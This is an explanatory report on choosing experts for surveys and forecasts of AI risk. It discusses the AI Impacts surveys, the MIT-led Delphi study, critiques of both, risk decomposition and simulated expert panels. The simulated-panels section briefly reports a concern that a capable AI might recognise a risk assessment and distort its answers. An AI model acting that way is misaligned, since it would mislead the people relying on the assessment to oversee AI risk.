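# Choosing experts for surveys and forecasts of AI risk

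## Why AI risk has no ready-made group of experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get judgements, often probabilities, from knowledgeable people when data are lacking. Climate scientists have used it to estimate how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and engineers have used it to estimate the cost of a new kind of small nuclear reactor. Since the 1970s, researchers have also asked experts about artificial intelligence. Some questions are about dates, such as the year machines will match human intelligence. Others are about AI risk, the chance that advanced AI does harm on a very large scale, up to existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

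In an elicitation, a researcher writes a question, gathers a respondent pool (the people whose answers the study collects), records their judgements, and summarises them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* adds intermediate steps in which the organisers choose the form that the probabilities will take, review the evidence, and run the session in a way that limits psychological bias. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD collected expert judgements of what AI systems can do, distinguish two ways to produce the summary. The organisers can average the answers, with equal weights or with more weight for people who did well on a test, or they can have the experts talk until they agree. A Delphi study combines the two by having respondents answer anonymously, see the group's answers, and revise their own in a further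 round if they wish.

For many subjects, choosing whom to survey is easy. A study of rain forecasts, for example, needs meteorologists. AI risk has no equally obvious group to ask, partly but not only because the field is young.

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) argues that elicitation should be used only where the best available research will still leave people without the knowledge they need in time for a decision, and not as a cheap alternative to research. AI risk easily meets this condition. His talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* adds a second condition that is much harder to meet, which is that somebody must have predictive expertise on the topic. People can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it. Morgan grows more doubtful as a question moves away from empirical science and well-tested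 models, towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave. A catastrophe from AI would depend on both the technology and people's behaviour, so part of the question is of the kind for which he most doubts that experts exist.

### Three uses, three pools

Researchers use elicitation for at least three purposes, and a good pool for one can be a bad pool for another.

One purpose of a survey is to describe what a profession thinks, for instance what share of machine-learning researchers consider extinction from AI a serious possibility. The respondents then have to be a representative sample of the profession, and every answer counts equally, however foolish, because the aim is to measure opinion.

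Another reason to survey experts is to estimate a probability, and representativeness matters much less for that. If only three people in the world could forecast AI catastrophes well, a researcher could ask those three and ignore everyone else.

The third is to map possible scenarios, which is close to what Morgan has in mind for most elicitations. He wants the range of responsible judgement in a field, so he looks for people who together represent all its major perspectives, and he has found them by reading the literature himself. He generally prefers to show their answers side by side rather than average them, because if experts hold very different models of the science, the average may be a view that none of them holds.

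The average answer of a thousand machine-learning researchers describes what those researchers believe, but it is easy to start treating it as a forecast. It is evidence about catastrophe only to the extent that they can predict such things, and even a perfect sample doesn't show that they can.

### When experience makes an expert

Whether anyone can predict such things depends a good deal on the task. Psychologists of decision-making kept finding that experts made biased, flawed judgements, while cognitive scientists kept finding that experts outclassed novices in nearly everything. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argues that the two groups reached different conclusions because they had studied different domains, the first mostly behavioural ones such as clinical psychology and the second mostly static ones such as physics. In Shanteau's theory, competence has five components: knowledge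 of the domain, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. He thought researchers had neglected the last of these. In his account, experts do well when the things they judge stay constant, when the problem concerns objects rather than behaviour, when it recurs, when they can split it into parts, and when they get feedback.

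Weather forecasting has the two features that matter most here, repetition and feedback. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days, her colleague gives 50% for the same days, and it rains on 140 of them. We can tell that her forecasts were better without comparing their credentials. She has also had 200 chances to learn. Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only when the task is predictable and feedback is immediate and accurate. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a chapter on the use of experts in conservation, gives the same explanation for weather forecasters' strikingly good record. It also notes that for long-range risk estimates, the outcome is known too late to show who judged best.

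Now take two people who disagree about an AI catastrophe by 2050, one at 5% and the other at 0.5%. They will get one outcome between them. If no catastrophe happens, the first gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second 99.5%. The ratio of those two numbers is about 1.05, and that ratio is all the evidence the outcome supplies about which of them judged better. After a quarter of a century of waiting, an observer would have learned almost nothing. (If the catastrophe does happen, the ratio is 10 in favour of the first, but there may be nobody around to do the scoring.)

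Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied this kind of reasoning to predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and concluded that the task is one at which experts are unlikely to perform well. They also reported that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable in a set of 95 dated predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found an error in this comparison. The spreadsheet had no column for experts, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, where one of the values was "expert authority". As a result, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

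Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions put its arrival 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, and a difference between groups does not show which group is right. The argument from the nature of the task therefore still stands, but its best-known statistic no longer supports it.

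The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, repeated the argument about missing feedback and changing stimuli but pointed to a 1973 survey in which the experts did rather well. When asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, they most often chose "more than 50 years". This is only one good answer to one question, but it counts against the view that AI researchers know nothing useful about timing.

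### What a single question demands

No single profession has all the knowledge needed to assess AI risk. To answer the question "What is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050?" well, a person would have to know how AI systems are built and how their abilities are likely to grow. They would also have to know how companies and states behave, including what firms release under pressure from competitors, what regulators can stop, and what armies do with a new capability. They would need to explain how a faulty or misused system would lead to millions of deaths, and then turn all this into a number.

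A toy calculation shows how little one kind of knowledge settles. Say that the chance of sufficiently powerful systems by 2050 is 80%, the chance that somebody deploys them without adequate control is 30%, and the chance that this leads to catastrophe is 10%. Multiplied together, these give 2.4%. A second respondent agrees about the technology but puts the other two steps at 10% and 3%, and arrives at 0.24%. The two have identical views on machine learning and differ tenfold on the risk. (Real scenarios have more than one route to disaster, which makes things worse.)

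Several groups each hold a part of what the question needs:

- Machine-learning researchers design and train the systems. They know which methods work, which fail and how, but nothing in that job gives them practice at predicting a ministry.
- Governance analysts study laws, standards, corporate incentives and relations between states as they bear on AI.
- Existential-risk scholars compare the ways in which civilisation could end, including pandemics and nuclear war. They have thought longest about how harm could reach that scale, and human extinction has no past cases for them to learn from.
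- Staff of AI companies see unreleased models, internal test results and schedules. They may also have money and reputation riding on the answer, and contracts that limit what they can say.
- Defence analysts know how armed forces buy, test and use new systems, and how crises escalate. Some of what they know is secret.
- Forecasters, among them superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments), practise putting numbers on events and finding out how they did. On any of the subjects above they may be beginners.

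These groups differ in the kind of expertise they have as well as in their subject. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgement about major accidents, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe three things that could make a person forecast better than others: private information, an understanding of the causes, and general skill at extrapolating from the past. Company staff are the most likely to have private information, machine-learning researchers to understand the causes (for the technical part), and forecasters to be skilled at extrapolation. Rae and Alexander also conclude that all three are weakest where there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood. That is a fair description of AI catastrophe, so a study that recruited all six groups could still lack predictive skill.

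Knowing how states behave seems to help less with prediction than one might hope. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports that political experts with an average of 12 years in their field beat undergraduates but barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. *The limits of expert judgment*, in The Living Library, reports that social scientists who made forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic were generally no more accurate than samples of the public. Teams with expertise in the exact thing they were forecasting did better, and so, on the whole, did teams that mixed scientists from different fields. This is some reason to consult several groups of experts.

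Subject experts may also struggle to express their judgements as numbers. Health researchers call the ability to do this accurately "normative skill", and *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reports that several teams doubted whether health professionals had it. Verbal probabilities are also unreliable because people interpret them differently. In an exercise described by Morgan, members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on the word "likely", and the lowest probability they would attach to it varied across four orders of magnitude. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* still recommends people with knowledge of the subject over people with training in probability. But it also recommends asking for quantities that the expert might observe directly,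 and no machine-learning researcher has observed an AI catastrophe.

When no single group has all the relevant knowledge, a survey can divide the question among several groups. In *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of what a health service gives up when it spends money on one thing rather than another, clinical experts first answered for their own disease areas. Policy experts then gave their judgements after considering the clinicians' answers. A more modest option is to let experts skip questions outside their field. Toxicologists and other specialists who took part in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covered two flame retardants, complained that they could mark "very low confidence" but not "out of my expertise". A governance analyst asked about neural network training would want the second option as well.

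### Answering the same question

Even well-chosen experts can give estimates that are not comparable if they interpret the question differently. Researchers on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project were building a model of the claims central to debates about existential risk from AI, and wanted experts to assign probabilities to those claims. They decided they first needed to know that the respondents were all answering the same question, and that it was the one the researchers meant to ask.

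AI surveys often ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. A date is of little use if respondents mean different things by the phrase, or if some of them reject the concept. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has made a similar complaint about existing forecasts, and shows how much reasonable definitions can differ. Somebody interested in jobs might ask when machines could replace median workers in 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year of training. Somebody worried about losing control of AI might ask only about a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, but require the skill of the top tenth of workers and ignore the cost. Wording also changes the answers that the same people give. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* (2019) cites a survey in which AI experts expected machines to beat humans at every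 task far sooner than they expected all occupations to be automatable. The words "catastrophe" and "causes" are just as open to interpretation. One respondent may picture a war in which both sides used autonomous weapons, and another may count only the acts of a system that has escaped human control.

As a remedy, the project borrowed a card-sorting exercise from anthropology. A participant gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, adds cards for anything missing, and explains the choices aloud while the researchers ask questions. The groupings and explanations show how that person divides up the subject. When the researchers described the exercise, they had tried it only among themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results of many sessions.

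Some questions make sense only to people who already worry about AI risk, so the wording of a question affects whom to ask. The project's researchers gave the example of "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that come to pursue goals of their own. People outside the debate cannot usefully answer questions about them, so the answers come from insiders and lean towards their views. Plainer wording would let outsiders answer, but it might lose the distinction that the question was meant to capture. The researchers thought that the right experts vary with the question. They considered the AI safety community (the people and organisations whose main work is reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI) best placed on disputed definitions, and machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or even evolutionary biologists best placed on other points.

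### From a group to a list of names

After choosing a group, a researcher needs a sampling frame, which is the list from which the study invites respondents, and an eligibility rule, which is the stated condition for counting as an expert in that study. *Quantifying the risk of vector-borne disease transmission attributable to genetically modified vectors*, a study of genetically modified mosquitoes, illustrates both on a small scale. The relevant knowledge was spread over so many research fields that the team gave up on a random sample and used their own professional contacts as the frame. To be eligible, a person needed expertise in the three diseases concerned and independence from the group that had developed the mosquitoes. The team also wanted institutions in Africa, Europe and North America to be represented. They invited 16 people, and seven agreed to come.

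Seven people may be enough to map a range of views, but they cannot support a statement such as "40% of entomologists believe". A researcher needs a list that covers the whole profession to make that kind of claim. Medical researchers can often start from a register of licensed doctors, but no such register exists for AI risk. Even for the narrower task of judging current AI abilities, Baret and colleagues had to build their list by hand from laboratory websites, conference attendance lists and personal recommendations. They contacted about 170 experts, 119 of whom their existing core group had suggested. The rule for deciding who counts as an expert on AI risk is still disputed.

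Then there are the people who do not reply. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who decline to answer differ in their views from those who answer. For an average it has a simple form:

error = (1 − response rate) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

If 1,000 researchers receive a survey, 200 answer with an average risk of 10%, and the other 800 would have averaged 4%, the true average is 5.2% and the survey overestimates it by 4.8 percentage points. With 800 answers and the same gap in views, the error would be 1.2 points. A low response rate does not bias the average if the people who answer and the people who don't have similar views, but the researcher cannot see the views of those who don't answer. On AI risk, even the direction of the bias is hard to guess. People who worry about AI may be eager to answer, and people who find the subject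 silly may delete the invitation, which would raise the average. An engineer who has seen something alarming in an unreleased model may not answer because her employer forbids her to talk, which would lower it.

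## Setting the rule for who counts as an expert

Researchers have four main ways to decide who counts as an expert on AI risk. They can look at what a person has published, what jobs the person has held, whether other experts vouch for them, or how accurate their past forecasts were. These rules select very different people, as four imaginary candidates show.

| Candidate | Publications at AI conferences | Job in AI risk | Nomination by peers | Past accuracy |
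|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, third author of one paper on image recognition | In | Out | Probably out | Out |
| Security engineer, five years at an AI company, no publications | Out | In | In, if colleagues are already on the panel | Out |
| Retired accountant with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments | Out | Out | Probably out | In |
| Virologist, 20 years of work on dangerous pathogens, none on AI | Out | Out | Probably out | Out |

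The publication rule takes little work to apply, and outsiders can check how a team applied it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes this case for a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers. The survey team writes to every author it can contact from six leading AI conferences and journals, and so avoids what it calls "less transparent judgments of expertise". This report calls people invited on this basis AI authors. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also relied on authorship, because they found no existing list of AI researchers to sample from. They took names from the preprint site arXiv, which company and government researchers use as well as academics. The rule still let in some people who don't work on AI, since 32 of the roughly 4,000 respondents had jobs that did not involve it at all. It also misses people whose employers forbid them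 to publish and people who write internal reports or policy papers.

A job rule can include the security engineer if the researcher considers the engineer's employer relevant. But it measures how long someone held a post, not what they learned there. Nomination can correct for this because colleagues know who is good, but they also tend to name people they like and agree with, so an able dissenter can easily be left out. Past accuracy is the only one of the four rules that tests prediction. But few machine-learning researchers or officials have entered a forecasting tournament, so a strict accuracy rule would exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject from working on it.

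None of the four rules includes virologists, which is a serious omission if the question is whether AI could help somebody start a pandemic.

### The MIT-led Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues combined a job rule with a publication rule and recruited experts partly by nomination. Their three-round Delphi study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran from September to November 2025. In it, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons.

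The team defined an expert as anyone who had worked on, researched or otherwise knew a great deal about how to find, judge or deal with the harms AI can cause. Under this definition, a lawyer who has spent years on AI regulation is an expert, but a gifted engineer who has never thought about misuse is not. A survey of AI authors would include the engineer and leave out the lawyer.

Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The role could be at an AI research lab, a governance or safety organisation, a government AI agency or a policy think tank, or it could be a university post focused on AI governance or risk. Policy documents and widely circulated preprints counted as contributions, which helped people outside universities. The team applied the rule through screening questions at the start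 of the survey, so it relied largely on people's own accounts of their careers.

The job condition alone would have produced almost the same panel. Of the 272 panellists, 269 met it by having two years of experience, 231 had the three contributions, and 228 had both. Only three people therefore qualified on their contributions alone, compared with 41 on their job alone.

A two-year minimum is easy to meet. Someone who moved into AI governance in the summer of 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT's release, would have met it. But a longer minimum would have introduced its own bias. Many of the people already working on AI risk in 2015 chose the field because they were worried about it, and a ten-year rule would have made them a much larger share of the panel.

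Saeri and colleagues recruited through four channels:

- They emailed people from a database that they had compiled from conference attendees, authors of publications and professional referrals.
- They used snowball sampling, in which participants nominated colleagues.
- They put up a public form on which people could nominate themselves.
- They approached people through professional networks.

They could track responses only for the database and the nominations, through which they invited 826 people. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. That suggests that about 109 panellists, or 40% of the total, came through the public form and the professional networks. This group has no response rate because nobody knows how many others saw the form and ignored it.

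The resulting panel was mostly researchers. Of the 227 people in the breakdown by employer, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations, or 69% in total. Twelve worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. MIT's public web page for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the kinds of expert starting with risk practitioners from financial services and other large corporations, followed by AI safety institutes, universities and government policymakers. A reader of that list might not guess how few officials there were. The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were from North America or Europe, and two were from Africa.

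The three rounds took a good deal of work, and 214 people (79%) finished all of them. Dropouts can distort the results of a Delphi study more than those of a single survey, because panellists who see that they disagree with almost everybody may stop answering, which makes the group look more united than it was.

Many panellists also became co-authors. The report lists 188 authors and names several dozen other experts in its acknowledgements, while the rest chose to stay anonymous. Five core researchers designed and ran the study, and the contribution statement credits everybody else with investigation and with reviewing and editing the text. Authorship is a reasonable reward for three rounds of questions, but it is worth more to some experts than to others. A doctoral student or an independent consultant gains a publication alongside MIT researchers. An engineer at an AI company may need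 her employer's permission to be named, and may decide not to bother. More than 30 of the 188 authors give their affiliation as "Independent", which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They add that panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, which may be the ones that worry them most. The researchers chose specialists over forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accepted that the resulting probabilities might be less well calibrated, meaning further from how often such events occur.

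These choices affect how far the main result can be trusted. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, if companies and governments carry on as they are. If the self-nominated experts were unusually worried, those figures are too high, and nobody can work out by how much. The ranking of the risks may be unreliable too. A general tendency to worry would push up all 24 together, but a different subset of the panel, ranging from 34 to 163 people, rated each risk, so some of the differences between risks may be differences between the people who rated them.

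### The dispute over privileged access

The MIT-led team at least asked people who work on harm. AI Impacts surveys people who have published AI research, most of whom do not work on harm, and asks them how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) object that such a survey treats its respondents as having "privileged access" to knowledge of the future.

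One reason they give is that a survey that collects probabilities hides the diversity and doubt that are normal among scientists, and leaves no room for respondents to describe the risks in their own way. They also draw on the sociology of technology, which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. On this view, the person who trains the models knows best how little anyone understands them, and a survey that requires her to give a percentage hides this lack of understanding.

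The UCL team preferred to ask researchers about their own field. When it asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% of researchers named existential risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Both teams invited researchers who had published AI papers, so they disagree less about whom to invite than about which questions those researchers are qualified to answer.

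O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their data support the idea that closeness to the technology brings uncertainty. This support looks weak because the theory is about people one step removed from the technology, such as executives, investors and commentators. O'Donovan and colleagues did not survey these people as a group, and instead compared AI researchers with the British public. They also found a wide spread of worries among the AI researchers, but researchers can disagree with one another while each is quite sure of their own opinion.

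AI Impacts had already answered this sort of criticism in its FAQ. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true, but the surveys show it is false. Second, guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is betting on some view of its harms and benefits, even if nobody has written that view down. AI Impacts prefers trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. Where they don't, it thinks the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. It does not claim that the forecasts are very reliable, and it recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis.

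The first argument holds even if AI authors cannot predict anything, because it depends only on what they believe. The argument that somebody has to guess is weaker than it looks, because it is an equally good reason to ask superforecasters or historians of technology. The case for asking AI authors in particular depends on their being "relatively well-informed", and they are well informed about only some parts of the question.

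### Experience as the test

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) offer a more exact way to describe what a group is qualified to judge. Scholars in their field had long argued that technical decisions affecting the public lack legitimacy if only certified scientists take part. Collins and Evans thought this argument had created a new difficulty, which they call the problem of extension. Once there is no boundary between experts and the public, there are no grounds for limiting who takes part, and everybody has an equal claim to settle technical points.

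Collins and Evans propose tying expertise to experience instead of certificates, and keeping it separate from political rights. One of their cases is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose land received radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they knew things about grazing and their own hills that the scientists advising them did not. Collins and Evans therefore count the farmers as experts on part of the problem, but they don't count every member of the public as one.

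Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist. A person with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, as a surgeon can operate. A person with interactional expertise cannot do the work but has spent long enough among those who do to discuss it competently with them. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their later work, also lists some lower grades. Popular understanding is adequate only where the science is settled. A person with primary source knowledge has read the technical papers but may not know which of them people in the field take seriously.

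This supports much of the UCL objection. AI authors have contributory expertise in building and studying AI systems, but not in how governments and armies behave. Nobody has contributory expertise in AI catastrophes, because nobody has been through one.

AI authors' judgement is still worth more than a layperson's on whether a training method is likely to scale or whether a safeguard can be removed. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to hear more diverse views and the public to take part in decisions about AI. Collins and Evans's distinction between expertise and rights is useful here, because citizens can be entitled to a say in what happens to them without being good at estimating probabilities. A survey of their worries helps give them that say, but a forecast needs people who can estimate probabilities well.

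The same test makes AI Impacts' phrase "relatively well-informed" more precise. Published AI researchers are well informed about the technical steps on the way to a catastrophe, so a survey could reasonably rely on their answers about those steps. The probability of extinction also depends on all the other steps, and most of these researchers have at best a popular understanding of those.

The MIT-led study's rule for its panel asks for two years in a role, so it selects for experience, as Collins and Evans would want. But two years at a think tank is experience of analysing AI policy. Some of the panellists have presumably never trained a model, responded to a cyberattack or worked in a high-security laboratory. Their expertise in those subjects is interactional, if they have talked to enough of the people who do such work. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and Evans repeat a warning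 that merely invoking interactional expertise should not be enough to earn a person a part in technical decisions. Somebody who speaks fluently at AI safety conferences may not have learned the language of virology.

### Too few people know both sides

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The participants thought that the most valid estimates come from people with deep knowledge of a domain of harm, such as malware or pathogens, but that these people are scarce. People who also understand AI development are even scarcer, and the participants thought that only they could give meaningful answers.

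For example, suppose a researcher asks how much a new language model would help a small criminal gang get ransomware into a hospital. An investigator who has followed such gangs for years knows where they usually fail, but she will misjudge what the new model can do if she last tried one a year ago. An engineer who tests models every day knows what it can do but may not know which step the gangs find difficult.

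Requiring both kinds of knowledge greatly shrinks the pool of eligible experts. If a country has 1,000 suitable virologists and 2% of them follow AI closely, 20 people qualify. At the 20% response rate that the MIT-led team achieved, four would take part.

Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems behave in practice. A virologist who uses a model in her laboratory every week picks up some of this knowledge without trying, but it goes out of date quickly because each new model may do things the last one could not.

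The workshop considered forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists. Some participants noted that well-calibrated generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted that this would hold for questions as technical as how much a given language model ability helps with a particular step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues consider the matter unresolved.

### Splitting the question among specialists

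If hardly anybody can answer the whole question, a researcher can break it into parts that more people can answer. Nuclear engineers pioneered this method. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, divided a reactor accident into smaller failures, assigned a probability to each, and combined them. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method suits machines when engineers can list in advance the ways they might fail, which engineers can't do for AI systems.

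*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) still adapts the approach. For cybercrime, the modellers describe an attack using quantities such as how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They take starting values from past data where it exists. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if the attackers had a language model of a given ability.

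This gives the virologist a question she can answer. She needs no opinion about AI to judge how often a beginner fails to grow a virus. Judging how much a model would reduce those failures is harder and still requires knowledge of both virology and AI. But that question is now narrow, and a researcher could prepare her for it by letting her watch a model answer laboratory questions for an afternoon.

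The methodology breaks the question into separate quantities, but the same group of experts estimates every quantity in a scenario, because thinking about one often helps with the others. This makes sense because the steps are not independent. An attack might have three steps, each with a 50% chance of success with a model's help. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If a model good enough for one step is always good enough for the other two, it succeeds 50% of the time. Three specialists who each looked at only one step could all be right about their step and still get the total wrong by a factor of four.

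Somebody therefore has to judge how the parts are connected, and that work grows faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be related, so five parts have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the parts are independent, and that this is rarely justified because the abilities of language models tend to rise together. Workshop participants also doubted that very detailed models were worth building on such poor data, since the detail can make the result look more accurate than it is.

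How well the method works depends on the type of harm. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of the steps attackers take, so a researcher can match steps to people who know them. No equivalent exists for biological weapons or for loss of control over AI systems. Loss of control also has no past catastrophes that would show what the steps are, so it is not obvious which specialists should be asked about which part.

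### Simulating the experts

The second response to the shortage is to use language models in place of experts. A researcher instructs a model to answer as an expert, such as a malware analyst with long experience, gives it the evidence and the question, and repeats this with other invented experts. The simulated panel can then go through the same rounds as a human Delphi panel. This costs little and doesn't require recruiting anyone.

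How well simulated panels reproduce human judgement depends on what the researchers compare. *Scalable Delphi* tested them against two human panels that had estimated risks from AI in cybersecurity.

In the first comparison in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel simulated with Anthropic's model Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks in the same order as the humans but gave consistently higher risk estimates, which differed from those of one human panel by 12.8 percentage points on average. Another comparison covered ten quantities in a ransomware scenario. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but further away for counts, such as the number of attackers. The choice of model affected the estimates, much as the choice of panel does. Opus 4.1 predicted more help from the most capable AI systems than the humans did, while the estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were closer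 to the human figures.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports a much larger gap in the opposite direction. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The total comes from multiplying several estimates, so a gap that large can arise even when the individual estimates look similar. If the human estimates are 1.8 times as high for each of four quantities, their product is about 10.5 times as high. The human estimates also had a longer tail, so a few very high values pulled up the average.

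Few human studies are suitable for such tests. Researchers need each expert's answers, and the study must have come out after the model's training data ends, since the results may otherwise be in that data. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model can imitate a panel. Jackson and colleagues note that groups of human experts disagree with one another on these topics, so the standard of comparison is uncertain.

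They also note that a simulated expert's answers reflect its training data. Earlier work by Selby and colleagues found that models lean towards well-documented situations and disagree with one another, although giving them an expert role improved their output. They add that it is circular to ask language models how dangerous language models are, and that a more capable system might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that distort it.

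A language model told to act as a malware analyst with fifteen years' experience has a large amount of what Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge. It can imitate the way analysts talk, but it does not have that experience. Ten simulated analysts built on one model do not give ten independent opinions, because they all learned from the same text.

Policymakers may distrust these estimates even where they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the estimates with human oversight, but the overseer would have to notice when a simulated expert was wrong about the malware or the AI, and people who can do that are scarce.

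## Inviting the authors of AI papers

The largest surveys of AI researchers find people to invite through published papers. A survey team picks conferences and journals, collects the authors' names and email addresses, writes to everyone it can find and sends reminders to those who don't reply. It then tries to work out whether the people who answered think like those who didn't.

The best-documented example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. It produced the 5% median estimate for the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, describes the respondents as experts in AI research and not in forecasting. How well the answers represent AI authors in general depends on who replied.

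### From papers to inboxes

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, so the venues to choose from are mostly conferences. AI Impacts began with two of the most prestigious, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added ICLR, another top conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and one journal, JMLR. Anyone who had published in one of the six in the previous year qualified.

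The one-year window keeps the list current, but it drops a researcher who stopped publishing in 2020 to run a large engineering team. Each person on the list gets one invitation, whether they are a professor with twenty papers or a student in the middle of a long author list.

Adding four venues mainly raised the number of respondents, from 738 to 2,778. It could easily have changed the results too, since different people publish at each venue, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

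The quality of the email addresses affects a survey's response rate. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team had 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 bounced, leaving 18,459 that apparently worked. The reported response rate of 15% is based on the working addresses, and it would be 14% if all the addresses were counted. An email that doesn't bounce may still go to a university account that its owner abandoned after graduating, so the response rate among people who saw the invitation must have been higher than 15%, by an unknown amount.

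An address can also belong to the wrong person. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that 2,052 people responded in the 2024 round, but the team removed nearly a quarter of them because it had invited them by mistake, leaving 1,580.

### Getting a reply

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts kept it vague so that people's views on risk would not affect who replied. The team also announced the survey in advance, wrote to each researcher individually instead of posting a link that people could share, and sent many reminders.

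In 2022, AI Impacts tried several versions of its invitation, and each got a response rate of about 8 or 9%. Repeated reminders raised the final rate to about 17%, so roughly half of the respondents had ignored the first email. Reminders also help in checking for bias, because somebody who answers only at the fourth request is probably more like the people who never answer. If late respondents gave much lower estimates of risk than early ones, that would be a warning sign of bias.

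AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes, and estimates the cost at around $100,000. Payment gives people with no interest in the topic, whom surveys tend to miss, a reason to take part. It presumably motivates doctoral students more than well-paid company engineers, so it may reduce the bias towards people interested in the topic but add a bias towards lower-paid people.

A 15% response rate is respectable for such surveys. AI Impacts cites Hamilton (2003), who analyzed 199 surveys and found a median response rate of 26%, with around 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

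| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 after exclusions | 10% | 10% on the general question |

### The worst case

The 2,778 respondents decided for themselves whether to answer AI Impacts' invitation, so they were not a random sample of the people it invited. For a random sample of AI authors of that size, the usual margin of error for a share near one half would be about 2 percentage points, but that figure does not include any bias from who chose to answer.

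Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents who put the risk at 5% or more, and *q* the same share among the people who did not respond. The share in the whole sampling frame is then

P = r × p + (1 − r) × q

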